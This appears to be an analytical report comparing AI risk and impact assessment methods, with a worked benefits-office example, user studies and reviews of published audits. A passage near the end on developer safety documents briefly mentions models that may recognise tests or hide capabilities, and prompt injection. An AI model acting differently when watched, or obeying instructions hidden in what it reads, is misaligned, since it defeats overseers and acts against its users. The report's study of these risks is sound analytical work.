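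The scale still contains value judgements about which harms are equally bad. Safety engineers have long made such judgements about injuries. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, for example, allows a severity band of 1 to 10 "Fatalities and Weighted Injuries", in which an injury counts as a fraction of a death. People will mostly agree that a broken leg is less bad than a death, though they may disagree about the fraction. They have much less reason to agree on how much property loss is as bad as discrimination.

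In the benefits office, wrong flags are serious errors affecting many people, so they belong in category 2. The chance that an eligible person gets one is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 under either design, even in group B, so both designs receive 2C. The outages delay 0.9% of applications, apparently without long-term harm, and receive 4C. A manager could learn from these ratings that the wrong flags matter more than the outages, but not which design to choose.

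The result also depends on how the office measures frequency. Khlaaf defines the "occasional" band either by a range of probabilities or as something that "will occur several times". The office could decide that several hundred wrong flags are more than "several" and change the code to 2A. Krisper describes a similar ambiguity in a car safety standard, where assessors can measure exposure by how often a situation occurs or by how long it lasts. Switching between the two could change the rating entirely, and a small change in a borderline case could halve the development effort required of a manufacturer.

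### What goes wrong in a risk matrix

Khlaaf's grid of frequency and severity is a risk matrix. Cox analysed such grids mathematically and found that a typical one could correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Very different risks can end up in the same cell, as the two benefits designs did. Different people can also give the same risk opposite ratings, because they have to interpret the categories.

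A matrix can even rank risks in the wrong order. Krisper retells an example from Cox about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. Both would arguably get the highest frequency rating under an older US military standard. The small spill has negligible severity and is rated a medium risk, while the large one is rated high. But the small spills add up to 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much fuel as the leak rated high.

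Cox's most striking result concerns hazards whose frequency falls as their severity rises. For these, a matrix can be "worse than useless", because decisions based on it are worse than random ones. A made-up example shows how this can happen. Likelihood and severity run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. One high rating makes a medium risk, and two low ratings make a low risk:

| Likelihood | Severity | Likelihood × severity | Matrix rating |
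|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | Medium |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | Low |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.07 | Medium |

The matrix gives the largest risk the lowest rating. Anyone using it to choose between that risk and either of the others would always be wrong, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time.

This pattern is quite common, according to Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's paper. It may be especially common in integrated assessments, which compare small, daily unfairnesses with rare disasters. Nobody has shown that AI hazards generally follow it. Cox's result is therefore a reason to check a matrix against actual numbers where they exist, but it doesn't prove that every matrix is worse than guessing.

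### Rating each right separately

In Mantelero's May 2026 note for EU-funded researchers, the assessor rates the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high, without numbers, and never combines the ratings for different rights. According to Rijo, an annex gives examples of how AI can affect the rights in 35 articles of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

Four judgements feed each rating:

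- probability: how likely the harm is
- exposure: how much of the affected group it could reach
- gravity: how bad it would be
- effort: how hard it would be for people to overcome the harm and reverse its effects

The assessor combines probability and exposure into a likelihood level, and gravity and effort into a severity level. Likelihood and severity then determine the level of risk to that right.

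Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, explains that there is no overall index because one right can't compensate for another. Even if the benefits office protects everyone's privacy extremely well, group B's applicants are still twice as likely to lose their money by mistake. Averaging a low privacy risk and a high discrimination risk would give a medium risk that describes neither. He similarly criticizes the single score in Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment and a summed index in an early version of HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method.

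Mantelero accepts that rights sometimes conflict and that someone has to balance them. He wants this to happen after the rating, so that a good reason for using the system can't lower its harm rating unnoticed.

His measure of exposure is useful for small groups because it is a share of the affected group. A harm that reaches nearly everyone in a minority of 300 people gets a high exposure rating, though in a simple headcount it might look trivial beside a harm affecting thousands. But wrongly refusing 5% of 200 people would get the same exposure rating as wrongly refusing 5% of two million, so the assessor should also report how many people are affected.

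Dropping the numbers prevents anyone from claiming that one right is at "twice the risk" of another. It doesn't solve all the problems Cox identified, because the assessor still combines ranks in tables to reach the level for each right. Two quite different risks to equal treatment can both be rated high. The method avoids ranking a privacy risk against a discrimination risk, but it can still mislead someone comparing how two designs affect the same right.

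### The Catalan template and tool

Catalonia's data protection authority (APDCAT) uses a very similar method, developed by a working group that Mantelero led. He told APDCAT in an interview that the group chose four levels so that assessors couldn't put everything in the middle. Krisper also notes that a scale with an even number of levels makes raters lean one way or the other. But he adds that people tend to avoid the extremes, so in practice many assessors may use only the two inner levels.

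The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan community of data protection officers, combines a data protection assessment with a fundamental rights impact assessment. It has tables for the same four judgements and for the levels that assessors derive from them. The rights assessment takes up only the last five of the template's 64 pages. It shares the description of the system with the data protection part, which saves some work, but an organisation that fills in the form from the beginning will spend most of its time on data protection.

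On 7 October 2026, the authority released a free desktop program for the rights assessment. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the user enters details of the system, selects the rights it may affect and gives four ratings for each right. The user then adds measures to reduce the risks, and the program recalculates the residual risk. The authority warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters.

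The Catalan group tried its model on four real cases, in education, social benefits, hiring and health. Mantelero told APDCAT that these cases helped to validate the model. They are good evidence that organisations can complete the assessment, but weaker evidence that its ratings are right, especially since Mantelero also thinks the result will always depend on the expert's skill and judgement.

The European Commission also plans an automated version of its own template. Deployers covered by Article 27 will have to complete that template, so they could use the Catalan ratings to prepare their answers but not to replace them.

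### Limits and legal balancing

Separate ratings leave the decision-maker free to accept almost anything. An official could read that the risk of discrimination is very high and still approve the system because it saves a lot of money. A limit prevents this. Suppose the benefits office decides before testing that no group's rate of wrong flags may exceed 6%. Design 1 has a rate of 8% for group B, so the office must reject it even if it saves money or has a lower total.

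The strongest argument for limits is that they protect people who would lose every time the office added up everyone's interests. Group B is less than a quarter of the applicants, so a modest improvement for group A can outweigh a large harm to group B when the effects are added together. Similarly, the EU Charter allows proportionate restrictions on many fundamental rights, but even a very useful restriction must respect the essence of the right.

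Somebody has to choose the limit, though, and the choice can decide the result. The office would have to reject both designs at a limit of 5% but could accept both at 8%. With the 6% limit, it would choose the design that wrongly flags 55 more people. A limit can also be too strict if the office doesn't compare it with the existing process. If human staff currently make mistakes in 9% of group B's cases, rejecting design 1 and keeping the old process would leave that group worse off.

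If the office measured design 2's rate of 5.5% on a sample of 2,000 people from group B, the margin of error would be about one percentage point, so the true rate could be 6.4%. An office that wants to rely on a limit therefore also has to decide how sure it must be that a design meets the limit.

*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) proposes legal reasoning in place of a fixed limit. It builds on an earlier model, by some of the same researchers, that adapts four factors from climate-risk assessment: hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. In the benefits office, the hazard is a wrong flag, and exposure depends on who applies. Vulnerability includes whether an applicant has savings, and response covers how quickly the office can correct a mistake. Two designs with the same error rate could therefore pose different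 risks if one office answers appeals in three days and the other in three months.

Assessors then consider specific scenarios. For police use of AI, for example, they would examine facial recognition separately from predictive policing. For each scenario, they identify the legal duties the system might breach and the rights it might harm. Where rights conflict, they apply a proportionality test. In its usual legal form, this test covers whether a measure serves a legitimate aim, whether it can achieve it, whether a less harmful measure would do, and whether the benefit justifies the remaining harm.

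For the benefits office, the search for a less harmful measure may be the most useful part. Staff would have to explain why they can't build a third design that keeps group A's rate at 4% and lowers group B's. They could also revise their conclusion when new facts emerge, which Ferrigno and colleagues treat as a normal part of legal reasoning. But the balancing still relies on judgement, so two competent lawyers could reach different answers. The researchers offer conceptual foundations and leave a formal model and working algorithms for later.

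### What each approach would report

The four approaches would treat the invented office as follows. The ratings in words are also invented, though an assessor could reasonably reach them.

| Approach | Design 1 | Design 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One numerical score | 456 | 511 | Choose design 1 |
| Common severity scale | Wrong flags 2C, delays 4C | Wrong flags 2C, delays 4C | No difference between the designs |
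| Separate ratings | Lost benefits medium, discrimination high, delays low | Lost benefits medium, discrimination low, delays low | Design 2 is better on discrimination; no overall verdict |
| Separate ratings with a 6% limit | Same ratings; group B's 8% breaks the limit | Same ratings; both groups are within the limit | Reject design 1 |

Design 2 wrongly flags 55 more people, but both totals fall within the same "medium" level. The separate ratings therefore misleadingly favour design 2, since it is better on one harm and equal on the others. An official who saw only the ratings would not know that equal treatment meant wrongly flagging more people, so the assessor has to give the counts for each group as well.

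### Double counting, other people's benefits and safeguards

An assessor can easily count the same harm twice. Suppose an assessor lists design 1's 440 wrong flags as lost benefits and then lists the 160 people in group B again as victims of discrimination. The total rises to 600, which makes design 2, with 495, look better. Krisper warns that two strongly correlated factors provide little more information than one of them alone.

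The assessor may have reason to add the two harms, because being refused money and being treated unequally are arguably separate wrongs. If so, the assessor should give discrimination an explicit weight and defend it, since listing the same people twice gives it a weight by accident. Separate ratings avoid a distorted total, but a long list of overlapping rights can still make one problem look like several.

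Benefits raise a different difficulty when they go to people other than those harmed. Under design 1, the system correctly handles 8,560 eligible applicants, apart from some delays. Suppose they all get their money a week sooner than before, and the office values this at a tenth of the harm of a wrong flag. If each wrong flag counts as 1, the benefit is 856 and the harm is 440. An assessor who subtracts one from the other will report that the system does more good than harm, although the 440 people wrongly flagged received none of the benefit.

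Economists sometimes defend such sums by arguing that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers. This argument is much more convincing if the office actually compensates the losers, for instance by using some of its savings to cover late rent and speed up appeals. If it doesn't, the assessor should report separately who benefits and who is harmed, even if the total is positive.

Safeguards can also reduce one harm while increasing another. Suppose the office has staff check every flag under design 1, and they catch half of the mistakes. Wrong flags fall to 220, and group B's rate falls to 4%, which is within the limit. But these staff used to process applications, so delays rise from 80 to 400. With the earlier weights, the score improves from 456 to 300 (220 + 400 × 0.2).

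The score helps here by showing that the safeguard is probably worth having unless delays are much worse than the office assumed. But it doesn't show that delays are now a bigger problem, as separate ratings would. An assessor who recalculated only the risk the safeguard was meant to reduce would miss this, so assessors need to rate all the harms again after each change, including the operational ones.

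### Does refusing to aggregate hide the trade-off?

Supporters of a single score have a good argument against refusing to combine harms. The office has to pick a design, so somebody will make the trade-off anyway. Choosing design 2 would wrongly flag 105 more people in group A and 50 fewer in group B. On this view, an official who chooses it acts as if a wrong flag in group B were at least 2.1 times as bad as one in group A, and leaving that figure out of the assessment only makes it harder to challenge.

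This argument is right about the decision, and it is a serious problem for an assessment that ends with a page of ratings. It is less convincing as a reason to put everything into one score. The official may have no exchange rate in mind. She may simply think a public office must not make twice as many mistakes about one group as about another. A score would replace that reason with a number she never used. It would also let an analyst settle much of the question in advance by choosing the weights, when the choice should be made by someone who has to answer for it.

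The office can show the trade-off without calculating a total. It can publish the number of wrong flags in each group and have the official explain in writing why 55 more mistakes overall are acceptable to keep every group below 6%. It can also calculate scores with several different weights to see whether the choice depends on them. In this example the preferred design changes at a weight of 2.1, so the official can't claim that the decision followed from the arithmetic alone.

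## Studies of people carrying out assessments

An official can explain a trade-off properly only if the assessors noticed the important harms and rated them sensibly. Researchers have started to study how well students, company staff and outside experts do this. The researchers have mostly measured what participants noticed, how useful they found a form and how often they agreed, rather than whether an assessment prevented any harm.

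### What a form leads people to notice

Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, had 38 university students assess imaginary products. In teams of three or four, the students played a machine learning scientist, a product manager and one or two representatives of the users. Each team filled in an existing form from Canada's Treasury Board, the US government's Chief Information Officers Council or Microsoft. Half the teams assessed a realistic video chatbot that people could use for anything, and the other half assessed the same technology used to conduct job interviews. The students answered the same questions before and after the exercise, all within one 80-minute class.

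Half of the students changed their minds about which value, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent for their product. Their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale. Some listed harms that nobody had mentioned beforehand, including job losses, and more of them suggested specific remedies than before. But every team used a form, so the students might have changed their minds just as much by discussing the product without one. Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests and treat their numbers as only suggestive.

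The differences between the forms are better evidence. Five students who used Microsoft's form listed stereotyping as a new concern, and nobody who used another form did. Several who used the US government's form started to worry about children. In both cases, the form included a question about that harm. A good question can therefore make people consider something they would otherwise overlook, and they may miss a harm that the form leaves out. One student complained that nothing in the Canadian form had made the team think about which groups a model might harm disproportionately.

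Teams with the general-purpose chatbot struggled because the forms, especially the Canadian one, contained questions about a particular use. Many students also said they knew too little about the product to answer well. This was partly because the case was imaginary, and they had only a one-paragraph description and no experience of hiring. However, Johnson and Heidari wrote the description to match what a real team would know at an early stage, so companies that assess a product early may have the same trouble.

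Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2024), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, tried a form on real projects. They developed it with 25 industry researchers and 16 people experienced in impact assessment or responsible computing. They then gave 15 research interns at a large US technology company a week to use it on their own work. The form asks who might be affected, what good the research could do, and what harm could come from intended use, accidental misuse or deliberate abuse. The interns spent 81 minutes on it on average, and afterwards rated statements about it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

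| Statement about the form | Average rating |
|---|---|
| It helped me identify people my research might affect | 4.40 |
| It helped me identify possible negative effects | 4.07 |
| It helped me prepare mitigations | 3.67 |
| I would recommend it to other researchers | 4.27 |
| I would use it again | 3.53 |

One intern had assumed that assistive technology for blind people could do no harm, but after filling in the form planned to change the design to avoid some unintended effects. This was the closest any of the 15 came to showing that the form improved a decision, though it was only a plan.

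All 15 interns agreed they would recommend the form, but only seven agreed they would use it again. Many found it too long, and it suited some fields poorly. One intern, who worked on the theory of reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and error), completed the form in 25 minutes, wrote 147 words and thought most of the impact questions did not apply.

The interns believed they had found more harms, but Deng and colleagues did not check whether they had. The study had no comparison group, and Deng and colleagues did not analyse the completed forms because doing so would have revealed unpublished research. With only 15 people, one different answer changes a percentage by almost seven points. Full-time researchers might also be less enthusiastic, since Deng and colleagues chose interns partly because full-time staff were reluctant to give up the time.

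### Two reports with almost the same content

Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template*, compared their template with an alternative. They revised it repeatedly with 14 AI practitioners and 6 compliance experts, drawing on the EU AI Act, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001. The template covers the system and its uses, risks, mitigations, benefits and governance. It sorts risks into three groups, based on Weidinger and colleagues' levels of capability, human interaction and systemic impact. A team would therefore describe technical faults and social effects in neighbouring subsections, though the template has no separate step for tracing one to the other.

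For the test, the researchers filled in the template for an app that supports people in meetings. They also wrote a baseline report with the simpler structure typical of earlier assessments. Eight practitioners and five compliance experts read each report for up to 15 minutes, in alternating order, and rated both on 12 statements. They judged the new report more complete and broader in its coverage of components and impacts. They found both reports easy to navigate and suitable for people in different jobs.

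The two reports contained almost the same information, but the new one arranged the risks and mitigations differently, described the intended use in a more structured way and added a list of benefits. Its higher ratings therefore show that readers thought it more complete, which is useful to know because managers and regulators have to read such reports. None of the 13 raters filled in the template for the test, so the ratings don't show whether a team using it would find more harms.

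The raters may also not have been fully independent, since some may have helped design the template they were rating. Bogucka and colleagues describe them as new participants, but the ages, degrees and specialisms listed for the eight practitioners almost exactly match those of eight people who helped design the template.

In a stronger test, similar teams would assess the same system using different forms. Reviewers who did not know which form each team had used could then judge the harms that team found. The EU's AI Office could try this with the deployers it is recruiting to test its draft template for fundamental rights impact assessments.

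### Practitioners on safety engineering

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer spent about five minutes introducing each of two safety engineering methods, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. The practitioners then discussed how they would apply each method to an AI system they had assessed before.

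The participants liked the structure of both methods. They thought FMEA could organise the brainstorming they already did, but would leave out the social setting unless the analyst already understood it. They liked that STPA starts with the people involved and what they could lose, though some doubted that a diagram of control and feedback could represent social relationships accurately. STPA also seemed to need more training and more cooperation between teams.

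These were first impressions, and nobody completed an analysis with either method. The interviews show that practitioners were open to the methods, but not that the methods would find more than their existing reviews did. Rismani and colleagues also note that neither method can determine whether a technology should exist. An analyst might use one to make a system that classifies people by gender slightly safer without asking whether anyone should automate that judgement.

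The practitioners' accounts of their own work are stronger evidence because they come from direct experience. A product manager said that sociologists tend to think about harm and engineers about failure, which made it harder to discuss a risk together. Another practitioner said that assessors often could not tell whether a future harm was 10% or 90% likely. Companies rewarded product teams for launches, and the people who found a problem did not always have the authority to get it fixed.

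Deng and colleagues found similar obstacles when they interviewed the 25 industry researchers at 12 companies. Many could not find out how product teams would use their research and left the assessment to those teams. One expert said assessments at their organisation improved drastically once researchers learned that managers and senior executives would read them. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests a company could improve its assessments without changing the form.

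### Looking for performance gaps

A team can also look for harm by comparing how well a task needs to be done with how well a model can realistically do it. For example, a voicemail transcript with a few mistakes is still useful, but a court transcript needs to be nearly perfect. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for making this comparison before building a system.

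The method is based on 774 cases: 261 in which AI caused harm, 449 industry case studies and 64 widely used applications. It consists of seven grids. A team uses the three main grids to consider whether the expected performance is good enough for the task, whether it will be worse for some groups, and how serious the errors would be. The other four grids cover the quality of the data, important information missing from it, how many errors users expect and tolerate, and how easily someone can catch and correct them.

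Saxena and colleagues illustrate the method with two tools from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Both use patchy public records to predict whether a child will enter foster care. Staff use one to help decide whether to investigate a family, so a mistake could separate the family unjustly or leave a child in danger. They use the other to offer voluntary support to parents of newborns, so a mistake may only mean an unnecessary offer. Saxena and colleagues conclude that the first tool needs excellent performance, which is unlikely given its data, while the second can be useful with moderate performance.

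This is a clear way to connect an operational weakness with its effects on people. But Saxena and colleagues analysed all six of their example systems themselves, already knowing which ones had attracted criticism. About 28 outside researchers and practitioners gave feedback on the grids, but no team used them on a system whose outcome it didn't already know. The examples therefore show that the method can explain past failures, but not whether it would have predicted them. The method also excludes deliberate misuse, so a team would need another method for that.

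### Whether assessors agree

Assessors agree fairly well when they rate something they can check. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of security controls from 0 to 3 in 30 instances. They gave the same score 60% of the time and were within one level of each other 96.7% of the time. Two people choosing scores at random would be within one level of each other 62.5% of the time, so the second figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. Many of the disagreements were about safeguards that a document described but nobody could confirm were enforced.

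In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, eight raters matched the original rater's severity level in 111 of 120 ratings. They practised on two examples, then answered 21 specific questions about each threat, and the researchers calculated the severity level from their answers. This suggests that detailed questions help people reach the same rating, though a shared set of questions can also lead everyone to overlook the same thing.

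Agreement was much lower when experts judged how an AI system should treat vulnerable people. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses, and the rest came from disagreement and measurement error. The experts agreed least about boundaries and ethical disclaimers, which are relevant to safety. Their disagreement followed a pattern because they had different views on what AI should do in mental health care, so clearer definitions would probably not remove it.

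Clinicians in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) rated how chatbots handled simulated conversations about suicide. In the most common kind of disagreement (27.5% of 229), one clinician chose "Best Practice" and another chose "High Potential for Harm". An organisation that averaged those two ratings would get a middling score that neither clinician gave.

These studies measured agreement in different ways, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Their raters judged individual controls, threats, responses or conversations, and no study tested whether two assessors would give a whole benefits system the same rating for discrimination. Still, the mental health results are a good reason for an organisation to have more than one person rate a serious social harm, and to record why they disagree.

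In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), pairs of annotators gave the same score 85% of the time when they rated how thoroughly developers and others had reported evaluations. People who agree that a report is detailed may still disagree about how dangerous the system is.

### Replacing opinions with observable facts

*Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) proposes 64 factors that assessors can document, so that they rely less on general impressions. Examples include the number of users, the sensitivity of the data and whether anyone has tested for bias. Some factors concern how likely a problem is, and others how much damage it would do.

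As a rule of thumb, an assessor starts at 1 on a five-point scale and adds a point for each relevant factor. If a system has many users and holds data that are both very sensitive and very valuable, a leak gets an impact rating of at least 4. The assessor then combines the ratings:

Risk score = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness / 5)

With likelihood and impact both at 4 and control effectiveness at 3, the score is 4 × 4 × 0.4 = 6.4. If the assessor raises control effectiveness to 4, the score halves to 3.2. At 5, it falls to zero, however likely or serious the harm would otherwise be. The score depends heavily on one rating that may still be a matter of opinion. The formula also multiplies ranks, which has all the problems Krisper described.

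The list of factors is more promising than the formula. The security raters who answered specific questions mostly agreed, and an auditor can check the number of users more easily than a general feeling that the risk is "high". But someone still has to decide whether a factor is relevant or data are "very sensitive", and a harm that depends on facts outside the list may get too low a rating. Murphy and Matthews did not test the proposal. They say it needs trials in different kinds of organisation, and that some subjective judgement will always remain.

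### Help from language models

Six participants in Bogucka and colleagues' study said they needed automated tools to fill in the report, and some of Deng and colleagues' interns suggested using generative AI for brainstorming. A language model could suggest harms that a small team would miss, but it could also narrow the team's thinking, much as the students' new concerns followed the questions on their forms. Two of the experts who advised Deng and colleagues similarly worried that if completed assessments were shared, researchers might copy the answers instead of thinking about their own work.

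*LITMUS* (2026), which matches descriptions of risks to uses of AI, includes a limited comparison of how people and a model label risks. The researchers had people check 50 samples and then asked GPT-4o to label the same ones. Agreement among the human annotators was satisfactory but imperfect. One sample connects a transport system with exposure to toxic content, because training data collected from public sources probably contain some. An assessor with a long list of such remote possibilities could easily spend less time on the likely harms. *LITMUS* does not test whether assessors find more risks when they use a model.

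Researchers could test whether a model broadens or narrows a team's thinking by having some assessors list risks before seeing the model's suggestions and others afterward.

### Involving the people affected

The practitioners whom Rismani and colleagues interviewed in 2022 wanted to involve affected communities but often lacked the time and money. One said that a team with diverse backgrounds could still assess a global product from an American point of view. Another explained that the company would have to find the right people, teach them about the project and help them contribute. An expert in Deng and colleagues' study also doubted that one research team could predict how its work would affect people in another culture or region.

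These are plausible reasons to expect participation to change the findings, but neither study tested whether it did. In the classroom study, every team had at least one student playing a representative of the users, which is a poor substitute for asking a real job applicant what could go wrong in an automated interview.

The 2023 analysis of image generators comes closer, because the analysts took their list of losses partly from workshops with artists. But nobody repeated the analysis without the artists, so it is unknown how many of the hazards the analysts would have found by themselves.

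## What published assessments and audits contain

People outside a company usually see only the assessment it publishes, so if the company studies a harm but leaves it out, they learn nothing from that work.

For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh, Chim and colleagues collected 186 reports between July and October 2025 that developers had released with their foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. They added 248 sources that appeared after release, such as research papers and leaderboards. Third parties produced 211 of these additional sources, developers produced 17, and the other 20 came from developers who tested competitors' models alongside their own.

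The researchers looked for seven kinds of social impact: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. They scored each source from 0 to 3 for the detail it gave:

- 0: no evaluation
- 1: a vague mention, such as a sentence saying that the developer checks for bias
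- 2: a concrete result with little about the method
- 3: enough detail for a reader to understand the result and its context

Developers scored 0.77 on average and third parties 2.64. Third parties gave more detail in all seven categories. Their estimated odds of a higher score were about 9 to 106 times the developers', depending on the category.

Part of the gap comes from how the researchers chose their sources. They included developers' reports even if these didn't mention social impact, but they found third-party papers by searching for social impact evaluations and kept only peer-reviewed ones. The comparison is therefore more useful for finding detailed results than for judging how much effort each side makes. The figure of 0.77 may also be too high for developers as a whole. In the reports they published at release, academic developers had the highest average, at 0.77, while companies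 and non-profits averaged 0.56 and government developers 0.36, so the average for all release reports must be below 0.77.

Well-known developers also differed a great deal from one another:

| Developer | Bias | Environmental costs | Privacy | Data and moderation labour | All seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.00 | 1.13 | 1.27 | 0.67 | 1.30 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 2.75 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.18 |
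| OpenAI | 1.47 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Mistral | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 |

Only 15 of the developers' 186 reports (about 8%) mentioned data and moderation labour, and third parties hardly covered it either. The published record therefore contains almost nothing about the kind of harm suffered by Khlaaf's labeller, who has to read material promoting hate crimes.

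Reporting on environmental impact has declined. The average fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.5 for those released a year later and 0.18 for those released in the third quarter of 2025. Reuel and colleagues date the significant drop to after the third quarter of 2023, though much of the fall in these averages came earlier. The early quarters contain few models (four in the third quarter of 2022), so one or two thorough developers could have raised the average.

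Comparing one company's releases over time avoids that problem. Meta reported in detail on bias for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. The researchers saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic. Across all developers, the trend for bias is less steady. The average rose from 0.32 to 1.09 between the second and third quarters of 2025.

### Why developers leave harms out

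The researchers also interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers, for 45 to 90 minutes each. One interviewee said evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are legally required. The same person said their organisation considers bias but downplays it in the current political climate. Companies test heavily for toxic content because a chatbot that insults people damages their reputation, but they keep quiet about their environmental impact because the figures might look bad.

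Other reasons have more to do with ability than willingness. Interviewees knew of few good methods for evaluating most of these impacts, and new ones take a long time to design. Some non-profits lack the staff. A developer that wants to report its emissions may not know where its computing takes place, because some cloud companies won't disclose even a data centre's zip code. This can't fully explain the fall in environmental reporting, though, because developers did more of it a few years earlier.

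Ten interviews are too few to show how common each reason is, and the researchers had more trouble recruiting people outside Europe and North America. A more important limit is that the scores measure how much detail a source gives, not the quality of the evaluation. A developer could score 3 by carefully describing a test that uses a poor benchmark.

The study also covers only part of what developers publish. Reuel and colleagues left out subjects such as biosecurity, and outside safety evaluators' reports on them. They excluded effects that depend on how people use a model, including inequality and lost trust, and systems that other companies had built on a developer's model. A developer with a low score may therefore still have published hundreds of pages about catastrophic risks.

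### What a developer's own documents cover

Anthropic, for example, publishes long safety documents but scored only 0.51. Its *System Card* (2026) for two configurations of one model, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, appeared on 1 September. A system card reports how a developer tested a model before release. This one covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and cyberattacks. It also covers user wellbeing, bias and integrity, so operational and societal harms appear in the same document.

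However, the summary doesn't express the results in the same terms. Anthropic rates the risk from automated AI research as low, and after recent incidents it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. It describes the results of the tests that include wellbeing and bias as mixed compared with Claude Mythos 5. A reader can't easily weigh these results against the risk ratings, which are levels rather than comparisons with another model.

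Some findings clearly affected how Anthropic released the model. The company judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, so Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has safeguards against such requests. Because the model was also better at cyberattacks, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for its cyber filters, and acknowledges that they will block some harmless requests. A stricter filter prevents some attacks but also blocks security staff trying to protect their own systems.

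Anthropic also applies different rules to the two groups of tests. It judges the overall level of risk under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has thresholds for dangers such as automated AI research and new biological weapons. It checks other behaviour against its Usage Policy. A bad result on bias would not by itself cross a catastrophic-risk threshold, though Anthropic may still delay or change a model because of it. The system card is closer to several assessments in one volume than to one assessment with a single test for release.

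The company kept a similar structure for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews chapters that run from catastrophic risks and cyberattacks to harmlessness and "agentic safety", which concerns models that act on a user's behalf. The agentic safety chapter covers malicious influence campaigns, where the model can damage public debate by doing what its user asks. It also covers prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads and makes it do something its user never wanted. An assessor looking at both could ask whether an attacker might use prompt injection to start an influence campaign.

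Anthropic argues its case differently in the misalignment chapter of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, where it divides the argument into eight claims. For example, it claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that known misalignment should do little harm, and that its safeguards would probably stop much of the harm that misalignment could cause. It also lists weaknesses in the argument, such as that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Critics can challenge a particular claim more easily than a single rating of "low". But the argument concerns catastrophic harm, so it offers little help with everyday harms such as a wrongly refused benefit.

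### New York City's hiring audits

Companies choose most of what they put in a system card, but New York City's Local Law 144 makes one narrow assessment compulsory. Employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and tell candidates about the tool. The city has enforced the law since July 2023.

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by the highest one. If a tool advances 30% of white men, the highest rate, and 21% of Black women, the ratio for Black women is 21 / 30 = 0.7. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a low one does not in itself oblige an employer to stop using the tool, although other discrimination laws may apply. The audit leaves out age and disability, and the auditor doesn't have to check whether the tool picks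 people who are good at the job, so readers learn about one societal harm and almost nothing about operational failures.

Few employers have published even this much. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports for 18, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates for 13. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others had broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their tool influences decisions enough for the law to apply. An employer that decides it doesn't can lawfully publish nothing.

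The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in a report published in December 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The city had received only two complaints about such tools in two years. The small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers were obeying the law, because applicants seldom know that software rejected them, and operators misdirected three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline.

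### Platform reports in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act requires much broader assessments from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, these companies must assess how their services, including their recommendation algorithms and moderation systems, could spread illegal content or harm fundamental rights, elections, public health or children. Each company must also pay an independent auditor to check whether it has met its duties under the Act. On paper, these requirements connect a system's design to its effects on society more directly than most AI rules do.

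The companies published their first reports, on 19 services, around the end of November 2024. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a coalition of campaign groups, reviewed them in March 2025. It found that the companies focused much more on what users post than on how their own product design creates risks, and that the reports gave too little data for outsiders to judge whether the safeguards worked. These groups want stricter enforcement, so they aren't neutral, but readers can check the reports for missing data themselves.

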